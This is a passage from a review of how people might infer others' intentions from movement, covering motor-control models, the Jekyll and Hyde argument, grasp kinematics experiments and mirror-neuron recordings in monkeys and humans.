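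So far this is action identification, or at most a way to find the motor intention. To infer prior intentions, Wolpert and colleagues added further layers of modules. The lowest layer deals with elements of movement, the next with sequences of them, and the highest with goals such as getting a drink of water. When a person acts, the higher layers set the priors of the lower ones. When a person watches someone else act, the weights of the lower modules pass upwards and help to identify the sequence and then the goal. If the movement were meaningless, the observer could identify it only at the lower layers. In 2003 they had not yet simulated this use of the hierarchy, so the step from movement to prior intention was still a proposal.

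Wolpert and colleagues acknowledge that a purely visual system could also recognise actions. Engineers had long used one such method, the hidden Markov model, to divide recordings of body movement into separate actions. It can also compare several probabilistic models, but it includes no controllers. Wolpert and colleagues argue that the motor system should do better because controllers produce the movements, and because one human brain is a better model of another than an arbitrary network. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not compare the two methods on the same movements, and a visual system with enough practice might do just as well.

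Wolpert and colleagues compare controlling an arm with influencing another person. In both cases someone sends out a signal, something hidden changes, and the result comes back through the senses. But people are much harder to model than arms. Their responses may take minutes or days, and most of what determines their behaviour is out of sight. It is also impossible to learn about a person by trying every possible signal, because someone who dislikes the first few may walk away. They think that people overcome these obstacles only because their brains are alike, which gives each person a good first model of everyone else. Heal and Goldman had relied on the same similarity in their reply to Dennett.

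### Guessing a goal and correcting it

In *Mental state inference using visual control parameters*, Oztop, Wolpert and Kawato (2005) built a working version that starts from the goal. The observer guesses the actor's goal and simulates the movement he himself would make with that goal. He compares this with the movement he sees and changes the guess to reduce the difference.

In one simulation, an actor reached for one of eight targets on a board. The observer did not know where the targets were and first guessed the centre. It made small random changes to the guess, mostly keeping those that reduced the error, and could reliably locate the target by about halfway through the reach. In another simulation, an actor grasped a hammer to drive in a nail, to pull one out, or to put the hammer away. This observer tested all three intentions in parallel and turned the errors into probabilities,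 much as in MOSAIC. It identified the right intention soon after the movement began.

The hammer simulation comes closest to what Blakemore and Decety wanted, because the observer infers what the actor will do next from how she grasps an object. But Oztop and colleagues had given each intention its own grasp. To drive in a nail, the hand held the handle with the index-finger side towards the metal head. To pull one out, the hand faced the other way, and to put the hammer away, it held the head. The simulation therefore shows that the method can infer an intention when the movement reveals it, but not how often movements reveal intentions.

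Herschbach (2008), in *The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control and Action Perception*, asks whether this is simulation in the philosophers' sense. A forward model represents the body without resembling it, much as a computer model of the weather represents a storm without resembling one. He therefore concludes that people who use a forward model to control their own movements are not simulating in Goldman's sense. But the observer in Oztop and colleagues' model also adopts the goal he would have if he were acting, and plans a movement to achieve it. These states do resemble the actor's. On this analysis, the goal and the plan make the scheme a simulation of another person, although scientists most often describe the forward model as the simulator.

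### Predictive coding

In 2007, James Kilner, Karl Friston and Chris Frith gave a related account of how mirror neurons could help someone infer an intention when the same movement can serve several. *Learning to understand others' actions* gives the example of someone in the street who raises a hand, perhaps to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp.

Their answer uses predictive coding, a general theory of how the brain works. *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* describes a hierarchy of brain areas in which higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, and lower areas send back the errors. The brain keeps revising its predictions until the errors are as small as possible. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* divides the hierarchy for actions into four levels: intentions, goals, kinematics and muscles. The observer starts at the top. As *The contribution of brain sub-cortical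 loops in the expression and acquisition of action understanding abilities* explains, the context leads him to expect a certain goal, from which he predicts the actor's motor commands and then her kinematics. If a taxi is approaching, he might expect the woman in the street to hold her arm up. If she flaps her hand instead, the error passes up the hierarchy and he changes his mind about what she is doing.

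Some of a monkey's mirror neurons for grasping respond even when the experimenter's hand disappears behind a screen before it takes hold of anything. This supports the account, because the neurons cannot be responding to the sight of the grasp, so their response may reflect a prediction of it. However, the finding would fit any theory in which the brain fills in what is hidden.

Like the schemes of Wolpert and his colleagues, predictive coding generates a movement from a possible cause, compares it with the observed movement, and favours causes that leave little error. The approaches differ mainly in how they search for the cause. MOSAIC runs a set of separate alternatives side by side, whereas predictive coding adjusts expectations at several levels until they fit together. Predictive coding also gives context a larger role, since the process starts from it. But as in the grip example, if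 hailing a taxi and swatting a wasp began with exactly the same movement, only the context could distinguish them.

### The correspondence problem

All these schemes, like Blakemore and Decety's proposal, need a way to map the sight of another person's body, which may be a different size, onto one's own body. Imitation researchers call this the correspondence problem. Wolpert and colleagues included it in their first step and explicitly left it unsolved.

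Oztop and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty of comparing another person's movements with one's own by describing movements in relation to the object. The distance between a hand and a glass, or the angle between a hand and the handle of a hammer, means the same thing whoever the hand belongs to. People plausibly monitor these quantities anyway to guide their own hands, so an observer could apply the same measurements to someone else's. This is probably the most useful idea in their paper, though they simplified the task by placing the actor and observer at equal distances from the board, so the observer didn't have to adjust for a difference.

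The solution does not extend to faces, because people cannot watch their own expressions as they can their hands, and a smile is not directed at an object whose distance they could measure. Oztop and colleagues suggest that people might learn socially to link expressions with feelings. For example, a child who eats something disgusting and sees another person eat the same thing and pull a face could come to link that expression with the feeling. A broader version of this idea is associative sequence learning, the theory that the brain connects the sight of an action with its performance because people often experience the two together. If the theory is right, mirror neurons result from ordinary learning, and observers should be worse at matching actions that they have rarely seen and performed at the same time.

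### When actor and observer move differently

Even with a perfect translation, the observer can interpret only movements that he would make himself. Suppose the woman in the invented example habitually drinks with a 9 cm grip, and she now takes hold of her glass that way to drink. Her grip differs by 3 cm from the guest's own grip for drinking and exactly matches his grip for clearing away, so the likelihoods for drinking and clearing away are in the ratio 0.14 to 1. With equal priors, he gives drinking a probability of only 0.12 and wrongly concludes that she is probably clearing the glass away.

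Watching for longer would not necessarily help him. If he saw her do it again and treated this as new evidence, the probability would drop to about 0.02. Even a context that made drinking four times more likely than clearing away would raise his original estimate only to 0.35. His calculation is correct, but he has used his own habits as evidence about hers.

Oztop and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations. When an actor reached for the target along a spiral, an observer that always reached in a straight line could not identify the target, but an observer that also used spirals could. Other actors first moved towards a false target to mislead the observer. A straight-reaching observer mistook the false target for the real one until late in the movement. An observer that used the same trick considered both a real and a false target from the start, and identified the real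 one much earlier.

Wolpert and colleagues suggest that people could learn a separate model of another person, or keep their own model and add a record of how the other person differs from it. The guest could then note that this woman holds her glass high. If she also holds it high when she clears the table, he would realise that he could not infer her intention from her grip and would use the context instead. But this correction would depend on what he had learned about her, so he would no longer be relying on simulation alone.

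### Knowing the context

The priors also need a source. In Wolpert and Kawato's scheme, people learn from experience which cues go with which module. Someone who wrongly expects a metal object to be heavy can correct the expectation within moments of lifting it. People often get no such feedback about others' intentions. If the woman puts her glass down again without drinking, the guest may never learn whether she was thirsty.

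Some later models include context, but their simulations do not test what it contributes. *Sensorimotor Coarticulation in the Execution and Recognition of Intentional Actions*, for example, includes a variable that could make pouring less probable when a bottle is almost empty. The simulations do not use this variable, so the observer has to distinguish pouring from moving the bottle by the actor's hand alone. The observer can do this before the hand reaches the bottle if the actor is already shaping the hand for the next step. As with the hammer, the researchers had chosen different grips for the two purposes.

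None of these schemes explains how the observer knows which features of a situation matter. The guest has to see that the end of the meal makes clearing away more probable and that the colour of the tablecloth does not. He may rely on general knowledge about dinners, as theory-theorists would expect, or he may imagine himself at the end of the meal and notice what he would want to do. Bayes' rule works equally well with a prior from either source.

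### Simulating without moving

If observers produce motor commands for the actions they see, something has to stop them from carrying out those commands. In Oztop and colleagues' model, the brain blocks the output of the premotor cortex before it reaches the muscles. The brain also has to cut off the usual input, so that the simulated movement does not respond to the position of the observer's own hand. Oztop and colleagues predict that this switch happens in the visual processing areas, where attention could select the actor's hand instead of the observer's. When they wrote, no study had shown how or where the brain makes the switch.

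Predictive coding makes the problem more pressing, because it holds that people move by predicting how a movement will feel, and the body then makes the prediction come true. Someone who predicted the feel of another person's reach would be liable to reach too. *Reflections on agranular architecture* proposes that the brain adjusts how much weight it gives to errors in the predicted feel of the body. The weight is high when a person acts, so the muscles work to remove the error. It is low when the person only watches, so the prediction can help explain what someone else is doing without causing movement.

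An observer using either mechanism alone cannot tell whose intention he has found. Oztop and colleagues assume that the brain marks each goal as real or imagined, and suggest that children practise this in pretend play, when they treat a banana as a telephone without forgetting that it is a banana.

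## How much a movement reveals about the intention behind it

Simulating the woman's grip helps the guest only if people grip a glass differently for different purposes, and researchers disagree about how often they do. The philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod argued in 2005 that the same movement can serve very different intentions, so simulating it cannot show why someone makes it. Cristina Becchio and her colleagues have since measured how people reach for everyday objects and found that their grasp often depends on what they will do next, although observers notice only a little of the difference.

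### Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde

Jacob and Jeannerod borrow two characters from Robert Louis Stevenson. Dr Jekyll is a surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. Mr Hyde is a sadist who applies his scalpel to the same part of the body with exactly the same sequence of movements, but his victims are paralysed and can feel everything. Jekyll and Hyde are the same man, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their build or habits. His motor intention is the same in both cases, but Jekyll wants to cure a patient and Hyde wants to enjoy a victim's pain.

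The argument against simulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Simulating a movement gives the observer, at most, the motor intention behind it.
2. The same motor intention can serve many prior intentions.
3. When two people make the same movement for different reasons, an observer who simulates it gets the same result for both.
4. Simulating the movement therefore cannot tell the observer which prior intention the actor has.

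*What do mirror neurons contribute to human social cognition?* (Jacob, 2008) restates the case and supports the second premise with less dramatic examples. A person presses a light switch in the same way to turn the light on or off. At a party, Jill points at her wristwatch in front of Bill. She may be telling him that she wants to leave, or that her watch is wrong. Bill could simulate her gesture perfectly and still not know which she means.

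This is why Jacob and Jeannerod say in *The motor theory of social cognition* that motor simulation is not sufficient for reading other people's minds. They add that it is not necessary either, because people attribute intentions to things whose movements they cannot simulate. Besides Heider and Simmel's triangles, Jacob cites an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched one shape apparently help a circle up a slope and another hinder it. The infants then preferred the helper. People must therefore have another way to attribute intentions, though they might still use simulation when they watch a hand.

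Jacob allows that simulation may play a role, and that an adult may routinely start from the motor intention when working out the prior one, but he thinks that getting from one to the other also takes something besides simulation. Tidoni and Candidi report Catmur's conditions for activity in the observer's motor system to be enough to identify an intention. The sight of an action would have to activate a single matching motor program, and that program would have to correspond to a single intention. The correspondence would have to be the same in the actor and the observer, and the intention would have to come to mind without further inference. Tidoni and Candidi reply that nobody makes exactly the same movement twice, even with the same intention. They suggest that context may supply a guess about the intention, which the motor system then helps to check.

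Jacob and Jeannerod's argument is valid, but it applies to more than simulation. If two identical movements have different intentions behind them, no method that uses only the movement can tell those intentions apart. A theory-theorist who saw only the surgeon's hand would have the same problem as a simulation theorist. Either could use the context, for example by noticing whether the person on the table is anaesthetised. The simulation theorist could then imagine being in the surgeon's place, although that would mean simulating a decision rather than a movement.

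Another premise of the argument is that the two movements are the same. That may be true for some pairs of intentions but not for many others, and we can only find out which by measuring the movements.

### How the next act changes a grasp

Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the brain*, reject the stipulation that Jekyll and Hyde move identically. They propose that Dr Watson could tell the two apart by how each reached for and grasped the scalpel, even if Hyde were working in an operating theatre.

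Experiments on this question keep the object and the surroundings the same and vary only what the person is going to do. *The visible face of intention* (2014) describes the first such study, in which people picked up a disk either to throw it or to fit it carefully into place. They spent longer slowing down when they were going to fit it. In a later experiment by Ansuini and colleagues, people grasped a bottle to pour from it, move it, throw it or pass it to someone. They extended their middle and ring fingers more when they were going to pour. Another group found that people put their thumb and index finger higher on a bottle to pour from it than to lift it.

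Some of the differences depend on whether the action involves another person. Becchio and colleagues found that people opened their fingers less widely, and closed them faster, before moving an object than before handing it to someone. Observers can use at least some of these differences. In a study by Manera and colleagues, viewers could distinguish social from individual movements from only three points of light, on the actor's wrist, thumb and index finger.

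Naish and colleagues, however, found that viewers could not tell whether someone would eat an object or put it down until they had seen part of what happened after the grasp. Ansuini and colleagues point out that Naish's group did not use measurements of the movements to choose its videos, so the grasps may not have differed. To settle the question, researchers had to measure the movements and test viewers on those same movements.

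### What the movement contains and what viewers use

In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) asked 17 people to reach for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Cameras tracked 20 markers on each person's hand, and the researchers calculated 16 features of the movement, such as the height of the wrist, at ten points between the start of the reach and the grasp. They then trained a statistical classifier to tell the two intentions apart, and it was right 92.3% of the time on movements left out of the training.

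New participants then watched videos of the reaches. Each video stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. The participants judged whether the person was going to drink or pour, and rated how confident they were. The researchers combined the answers and confidence ratings into a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the first experiment, 18 people watched the 100 most typical movements from one half of the recordings and scored 0.61, slightly better than guessing. In the second, 17 people watched all 256 movements from that half. They scored 0.53, which was not reliably better than guessing, and got about 52% of their answers right.

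For the third experiment, Cavallo and colleagues worked out which features the first group of viewers had relied on. The most important was wrist height about 70% of the way through the reach, with a high wrist suggesting drinking and a low one pouring. They used this analysis to pick the 100 movements that viewers should find easiest from the other half of the recordings. Another 17 people got 67.7% of these right, close to the predicted 69.7%.

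Cavallo and colleagues conclude that people can detect intentions from movement alone. The first and third experiments support this, since viewers had no other information. But the second is the best guide to everyday life, where nobody selects the most typical or readable movements for us to watch. Viewers also had only two intentions to choose from, whereas the guest at the dinner table would first have to think of the possibilities.

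The classifier's success shows that the movement contains information about the intention, which Cavallo's group calls encoding. The viewers' scores show how much of that information people use, which the group calls readout. Comparing the two is a little unfair to the viewers, because the classifier had precise measurements and was trained on movements labelled with the correct intention. Its success also isn't evidence for simulation in particular, because the classifier had no motor system with which to simulate the movement.

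People may find the full set of movements so hard partly because the same intention produces several kinds of grasp. *Doing It Your Way* (2016) sorted grasps by similarity and found three styles for pouring, three for drinking and two for placing the bottle in a box. The most common pouring style accounted for only 44% of pouring grasps, so a viewer who expected it would often be wrong.

Accuracy also depends on which movements people see and how they see them. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018), people correctly identified about 74% of grasps for drinking and 73% of grasps for pouring, again about as well as a model of viewers' choices had predicted for those movements. Most of these experiments show a close-up of an arm from the side, but *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (2021) used more naturalistic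 scenes, and viewers could not tell the intentions apart.

Asking people directly might underestimate what they pick up from a movement. In *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023) used an indirect test and found that seeing a grasp primed people's predictions of the act that followed. They conclude that people have rapid, implicit access to information about intentions. Their conclusion fits Blakemore and Decety's view that observers read intentions unconsciously, but the priming could equally come from having seen many people pour and drink.

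### Disrupting the link between movement and intention

If people use some of the information in a movement, something in the brain must connect features such as wrist height with intentions such as drinking. Patri, Cavallo and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Disruption of the Inferior Parietal Lobule Impairs the Ability to Attribute Intention to Action*, looked for it in two areas that are active when people watch actions: the left inferior parietal lobule, towards the back of the brain, and part of the left inferior frontal gyrus. They temporarily reduced activity in one area or the other with 40 seconds of magnetic pulses.

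Sixteen people did the task in three separate sessions: without stimulation, after stimulation of the parietal area, and after stimulation of the frontal area. In each trial they watched two reaches for a bottle, one to drink and one to pour, and said which was which. Without stimulation they were correct about 57% of the time. After stimulation of the parietal area they were no longer reliably better than chance, while stimulation of the frontal area made no significant difference.

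Another 19 people watched the same videos but only had to say in which video the wrist rose higher. They answered correctly about 82% of the time without stimulation, and stimulating either area had no significant effect. So disrupting the parietal area presumably didn't stop people from seeing how the hand moved. The wrist task was easier, which might have hidden a small effect, but the pattern was the same when the researchers compared trials of similar difficulty.

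Patri and colleagues then modelled how each person's choices depended on the movements. Stimulating the parietal area did not make the choices more random. People relied on informative features about as much as before, but more often drew the wrong conclusion from them, for example by taking a high wrist as a sign of pouring. The stimulation thus seems to have impaired people's ability to identify intentions, but not their ability to identify actions.

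The researchers also report that the movements in this study fully specified the intention, because their model classified every trial correctly. That 100% accuracy is probably inflated. They had chosen 60 representative movements and described each with 64 measurements, and so few movements are easy to separate with so many measurements. Cavallo and colleagues' 92.3%, from a larger set, is a better guide to how much information a grasp contains.

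The experiment is good evidence that the parietal area helps connect movements with intentions. It does not show that the area does this by simulation, because people could have learned the connection by watching others. *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding* (2020), which bears more directly on simulation, found that observers are better at identifying intentions when the person they are watching moves the way they do. A simulation theory predicts this, because the observer's own motor system would then be a better model of the other person's. But visual practice could also explain the result, since people see their own hands all day and so have had more practice watching movements like their own.

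### Autistic and non-autistic children

Comparing autistic and non-autistic people offers another test, because the two groups tend to move differently. If people interpret others by using a model of their own movements, each group should be better at reading its own members. Autistic people's difficulty in reading non-autistic people would then come partly from the difference in how they move, and non-autistic people should have similar difficulty reading autistic people. Alternatively, autistic people may have a more general difficulty reading intentions from movement.

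*Intersecting kinematic encoding and readout of intention in autism* (Montobbio, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022) tested both ideas with 35 autistic and 35 non-autistic children aged 8 to 13. The children watched a hand reach for a bottle and said whether the person was going to pour from it or put it somewhere else. Autistic children had made half of the 100 reaches, and non-autistic children had made the other half. A statistical model could identify the intention in more than 90% of the autistic children's reaches and more than 95% of the non-autistic children's, so both groups' movements contained plenty of information about intention.

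On average, the non-autistic children did better than chance and the autistic children did not. Neither group was significantly more accurate with its own members' movements, which counts against the idea that the difficulty comes only from a mismatch between how the two groups move. But children within each group differed widely. The choices of 20 of the non-autistic children depended measurably on how the hand moved, compared with 11 of the autistic children. The others may have been guessing, or using the movements in a way the model did not capture.

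Montobbio and colleagues also examined how children used the movements, looking only at those whose choices depended on them. Both autistic and non-autistic children picked out the features that distinguished pouring from placing when they watched members of their own group, but not when they watched the other group. Non-autistic children generally drew the right conclusion from those features, whoever was moving, while autistic children generally did not, even when they watched other autistic children.

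The advantage in finding informative features is to be expected if children use their own movements as a guide. But if simulation were enough to infer intentions, the autistic children should also have interpreted those features correctly in people who moved as they did. Linking a feature to an intention seems to be a separate step, as it was in the stimulation study. The samples are small, however, since only nine autistic children relied measurably on the movements of other autistic children.

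### Expectation against evidence

These experiments deliberately removed any cues about what to expect. At a dinner table, the guest has both the movement and the context, and Bayes' rule implies that he should rely more on the context when the movement is less informative. Chambon and colleagues ran four experiments, with 30 people each, to test whether people do this.

In the first, viewers watched a hand lift, rotate or move a plain block. The videos stopped 1.48, 1.56 or 1.64 seconds after the movement began, and viewers had to say what the hand was doing. In one session all three acts were equally common. In another, the researchers mixed in longer, easier videos in which one act made up 55% of the total, so that viewers came to expect it. The three acts were still equally common in the shorter videos.

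The second experiment involved a more general goal. The hand performed three acts in a row to build one of several shapes, and viewers came to expect one shape more than the others. The last two experiments showed two people playing a game in which they could cooperate or refuse to. Viewers came to expect the second player to do whatever the first had just done, a strategy called tit for tat. The second player showed this strategy in a single act in the third experiment and within a sequence of acts in the fourth.

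The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the intention was the one viewers had come to expect, followed by the percentage when it was not.

| What viewers had to work out | Shortest video | Middle | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single act | 57 / 38 | 69 / 62 | 96 / 91 |
| The shape that three acts would build | 65 / 41 | 78 / 62 | 99 / 93 |
| Whether a player would cooperate, from one act | 65 / 42 | 75 / 66 | 96 / 87 |
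| Whether a player would cooperate, from a sequence | 64 / 36 | 76 / 56 | 97 / 80 |

Expectation reliably affected accuracy for single acts only in the shortest videos, for shapes in the shortest and medium-length videos, and for cooperation in videos of every length. In the two games, viewers chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. When a player did something unexpected in the shortest videos, viewers did worse than that because they tended to see what they expected.

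People weigh what they see in a movement against what they expect, and they rely more on expectation for general and social intentions. This result is partly due to the design, because Chambon and colleagues built the sequences so that the individual acts did not reveal the shape, and viewers had little choice but to use their expectations. The experiments show what people do when a movement is ambiguous, but not how often movements are ambiguous in ordinary life. Viewers answered by naming the final act, and the researchers inferred from this what the viewers thought the player or builder intended.

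### Which intentions a movement can reveal

An observer who sees enough of a movement can usually identify the motor intention from the movement alone. In a study by Chambon and colleagues, viewers identified more than nine in ten single acts from the longest of the shortened videos.

A movement can also reveal something about the next act, such as drinking, pouring, throwing or passing, when that act calls for a different grip or speed. Patri and colleagues define an intention as the overall goal of a two-step action, such as grasping a bottle and then drinking from it. This goal goes beyond the motor intention to grasp, so if simulating a grasp can also reveal it, Jacob and Jeannerod's first premise is too strong. But the movement gives only modest information about the goal, since viewers often do little better than guess.

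Many prior intentions are further removed from the movement. The woman at the table may drink because she is thirsty, because she is nervous, or because she wants a moment to think before answering a question. In each case she is about to lift the glass to her mouth, so she has no mechanical reason to grasp it differently. The guest needs context, such as the salty soup or the awkward question, to tell these intentions apart. The same is true of Jekyll and Hyde, who are both about to make the same cut. For Ansuini and colleagues' proposal to hold, Hyde's excitement would have to affect how he handles the scalpel. It might, but experiments in which people prepare for different acts give little reason to expect it.

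Movement alone can reveal some social intentions, but others require context. Passing an object to someone requires a different movement from putting it down, so an observer may see the difference early. When Jill gestures at her watch at a party, the gesture is the same whether she wants to leave or thinks the watch is wrong, so Bill has to use what he knows about her and the party to tell which.

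Knowing the person matters even when the movement is informative, because people grasp objects differently for the same purpose. The guest would be better at guessing whether the woman meant to drink or pour if he had watched her do both before.

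## What the motor system does while watching an action

If the guest at the dinner table uses his own motor system to read the woman's intention, that system has to respond when he watches her reach. The evidence Blakemore and Decety cited suggested that it would, but left open whether he needs the response to understand her or it is a by-product. Avenanti, Candidi and Urgesi (2013) point out in *Vicarious motor activation during action perception* that recording activity in motor areas cannot settle this. Researchers also have to study people with brain damage, or interfere with the motor areas and see what people then find harder.

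### The discovery of mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma were studying F5, an area of the premotor cortex in macaque monkeys. Most cells there fire when the monkey grasps, holds or tears something. The researchers found that some of these cells also fired when the monkey watched an experimenter do the same.

Hickok's 2009 critical review, *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, summarises the most detailed early study, by Vittorio Gallese and colleagues. Mirror neurons made up 17% of the cells they sampled in part of F5, and just over half of these responded to only one type of action. They did not respond to food or objects alone, or to a hand miming a grasp. They stopped firing when the experimenter's action ended and did not fire again until the monkey itself acted, even if the object moved towards it first. So the monkey was probably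 not just getting ready to take the food. The researchers also found no activity in its hand and mouth muscles that would suggest it was copying the movement.

Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma proposed that mirror neurons explain how observers understand actions. Under their direct-matching hypothesis, the observer's brain maps the sight of an action directly onto its own motor program for that action, and observers understand the action because they know what they are doing when they perform it themselves.

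Hickok thinks this goes well beyond the evidence. Other cells in F5 fire at the sight of a graspable object, and most researchers think these cells link the sight of the object to a suitable grip rather than help the monkey recognize it. Mirror neurons might similarly link the sight of an action to a movement, without contributing to the monkey's understanding of the action. Hickok also objects that the experiments offered as proof never measured understanding. In one of them, about 15% of mirror neurons responded to the sound of an action, such as cracking a peanut. The cells could be responding to the action's meaning, but the monkey might simply have learned to associate the sound with the action.

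### Grasping to eat and grasping to place

A cell that fires at the sight of a grasp could help identify the action. In 2005 Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues reported cells that seemed to respond to the purpose of a grasp as well. They trained monkeys to grasp a piece of food and eat it, or to grasp an object and put it in a container. In some trials the container was right beside the monkey's mouth, which made the two movements very similar. In others the monkey put food in the container, so what it was holding could not explain any difference in firing.

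Some cells in the inferior parietal lobule, which also contains mirror neurons, fired differently during the same kind of grasp depending on what the monkey did next. Some of these cells showed the same preference when the monkey watched someone else grasp. Fogassi and colleagues concluded that the cells allow the monkey to predict what the other individual will do, and in that sense to read an intention.

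This is the most direct evidence from single cells that mirror neurons are related to intentions, but it has at least two other explanations. Hickok suggests that a different part of the brain identifies the goal and the motor system then prepares for what usually follows, for example by getting ready to open the mouth. In that case, the parietal cells would respond differently because the monkey had already recognised the intention. The two grasps may also have differed slightly, as human grasps for different purposes often do, and the cells may have responded to that difference. That would fit a simulation theory quite well, but it would mean the cells were sensitive to kinematics and only indirectly to goals.

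The experiment also involved only a simple kind of intention. The monkeys saw a familiar two-step action, and the cells at most indicated the second step. The monkeys did not have to infer why someone was eating, such as from hunger or boredom.

### Teacups in context

Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, looked for a similar effect in people. They scanned 23 volunteers watching three kinds of film clip. The first showed a hand grasping a cup against an empty background. The second showed a table with a teapot, a mug, biscuits and other things, arranged as if someone was about to have tea or had just finished. The third showed the hand grasping the cup in one of these two scenes, so viewers could tell whether the person was going to drink or clear up. In both scenes, the hand held the cup by the handle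 and by the body equally often.

An area in the right inferior frontal cortex responded more strongly when people saw a grasp in a scene than when they saw the grasp or the scene alone. Earlier studies had found this area active both when people act and when they watch others act. Iacoboni and colleagues concluded that it helps people understand why someone is acting, and suggested that mirror neurons there represent what the person will probably do next.

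Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022), in *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, object that the clips contained different numbers of items. Seeing a teapot can activate motor areas just because people grasp teapots, so the extra activity may have had nothing to do with intentions.

Iacoboni and colleagues foresaw this objection. They admitted that the main result could be the sum of a response to objects and a response to grasping, so they compared the two scenes directly. The area responded much more to the grasp before tea than to the grasp after tea, but they found no reliable difference between the scenes when no hand was present. This makes a simple explanation based on objects less likely. It is still fairly weak evidence that the area responds to intentions, because the hand may have drawn attention to different objects in the two scenes, or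 viewers may have found drinking more interesting than clearing up.

Even if the area responds to intentions, the experiment doesn't show that people discover them by simulating the grasp. Viewers saw the same grasps in the before-tea and after-tea scenes, so they must have inferred the intention from the tea things. As Jacob and Jeannerod would expect, they could not have inferred it from the movement alone. The motor system might have used the context to work out the next step, or another part of the brain might have worked it out and passed it on.

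Iacoboni and colleagues also thought that the process was automatic, because the frontal area responded similarly in the 12 volunteers told to work out the intention and the 11 told just to watch. But people who lie in a scanner watching a hand reach for a cup have little else to think about, and all the volunteers could say afterwards what the hand was going to do. A better test would give people a reason to ignore the action.

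### How closely watching matches doing

Blakemore and Decety propose that an observer estimates what his own motor commands would have been. This requires his brain activity when he watches an action to correspond in some way to his activity when he performs it, not just to occur in the same area. The simplest possibility is that each cell responds to the same actions in both cases. Researchers call such cells congruent.

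*Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* (Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings from 433 neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques. The monkeys grasped four objects, each requiring a different grip, and watched an experimenter grasp them. Of these neurons, 285 were mirror neurons, active in both conditions, and the other 148 were active only when the monkey acted. For the 240 mirror neurons with enough trials to analyse, the researchers ranked each neuron's responses to the four grips and checked whether the ranking was similar for doing and watching. By this measure, only 67 of the 240 (28%) were congruent.

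This study's low figure is not unusual. According to Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, many studies have found that half or more of the neurons active in both conditions respond differently in each. Contrary to the popular picture, only a minority of mirror neurons respond the same way to one's own grasp and another person's.

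The match might still exist in the pattern of activity across many cells. To test this, Chatzimichail and colleagues trained a program to identify the grip from the neurons' activity while the monkey acted, then tested it on their activity while the monkey watched. They also did the reverse. The program identified the grip better than chance in both directions, from about the middle of the movement until the hand was holding the object. Only the congruent neurons contributed to this result, unless the researchers first aligned the two sets of patterns mathematically, in which case the other neurons also contributed a little.

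The patterns of neural activity for performing and watching an action overlap, but they are far from identical. Zhao and Schieber recorded from neurons in three monkeys as they reached for, grasped and manipulated objects, and found that the main patterns for performing and watching mostly remained distinct. The ten patterns that best summarised activity during a monkey's own actions accounted for 65% of the variation in that activity, but only 33% when the monkey watched. Zhao and Schieber could partly align the two sets of patterns, which means the differences among the four actions studied were organised in a similar way in both.

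Chatzimichail and colleagues also found that the neurons' activity was closely related to kinematics. They could use it to predict the position and speed of the thumb, index finger and wrist, and how wide the hand was open. When they fitted a formula to predict the experimenter's movements from the activity of watching monkeys, it also worked reasonably well for the monkeys' own movements. But a formula fitted to the monkeys' own movements could not recover the experimenter's movements from a watching monkey's activity. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of simulation, in which observers interpret what they see using what they have learned from their own actions. However, the brain may translate between the two in a more complicated way than the researchers' formula does.

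These recordings have some limits. Each object always went with the same grip, so some of the apparent response to grips may have been a response to objects. The researchers also recorded movements and neural activity in separate sessions. Perhaps most importantly for simulation theory, neurons that were active only during the monkey's own actions were just as closely related to kinematics, so this relationship is not unique to mirror neurons.

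The recordings support a role for mirror neurons in distinguishing grips, which is part of identifying an action. Chatzimichail and colleagues suggest that these neurons may also help connect how someone acts with why, since people can sometimes infer an intention from small features of a movement. That is possible, but the experimenter always grasped the objects for the same purpose, and the monkeys did not have to show that they understood the action.

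### Recordings from people

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, but they have occasionally found cells that behave like the monkeys' mirror neurons. In *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025) looked for more in two people with tetraplegia who had electrodes in the hand area of the motor cortex and in the superior parietal lobule, a region near the top of the brain. In some trials the participants intended to lift, slide or rotate something with one hand. In others they only watched a video of the same action.

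The motor cortex responded strongly when participants intended an action and much less when they watched one. Only 7 of the units (single neurons or small clusters of neurons) recorded there in one participant responded in both conditions, as did 18 and 16 at the two motor sites in the other. In the superior parietal lobule the numbers were 76 and 61, and many units there preferred the same action whether the participant intended it or saw it. Bougou and colleagues concluded that passive watching did not produce mirror-like responses in single units of the motor cortex. Across the whole population of units, they found a weak overlap between the two conditions, mainly for the feature that part of the motor cortex represented most strongly during intended movement, such as use of the right hand.

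People may still have mirror neurons in premotor cortex, where researchers first found them in monkeys. The electrodes were in a different area, and Gallese and colleagues had found no mirror neurons in the corresponding area of the monkey's brain either, although later researchers did. The participants also could not move their hands as the people in the videos did, which may have weakened the response.

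Bougou and colleagues also measured electrical signals from the tissue around each electrode, and these responded clearly to observed actions even in the motor cortex. Such signals partly reflect the input an area receives, as do brain scans. A scan may therefore show activity in the motor cortex even when few neurons there are firing in response to the action, which helps explain why motor activity appears so often in scans of people watching actions.

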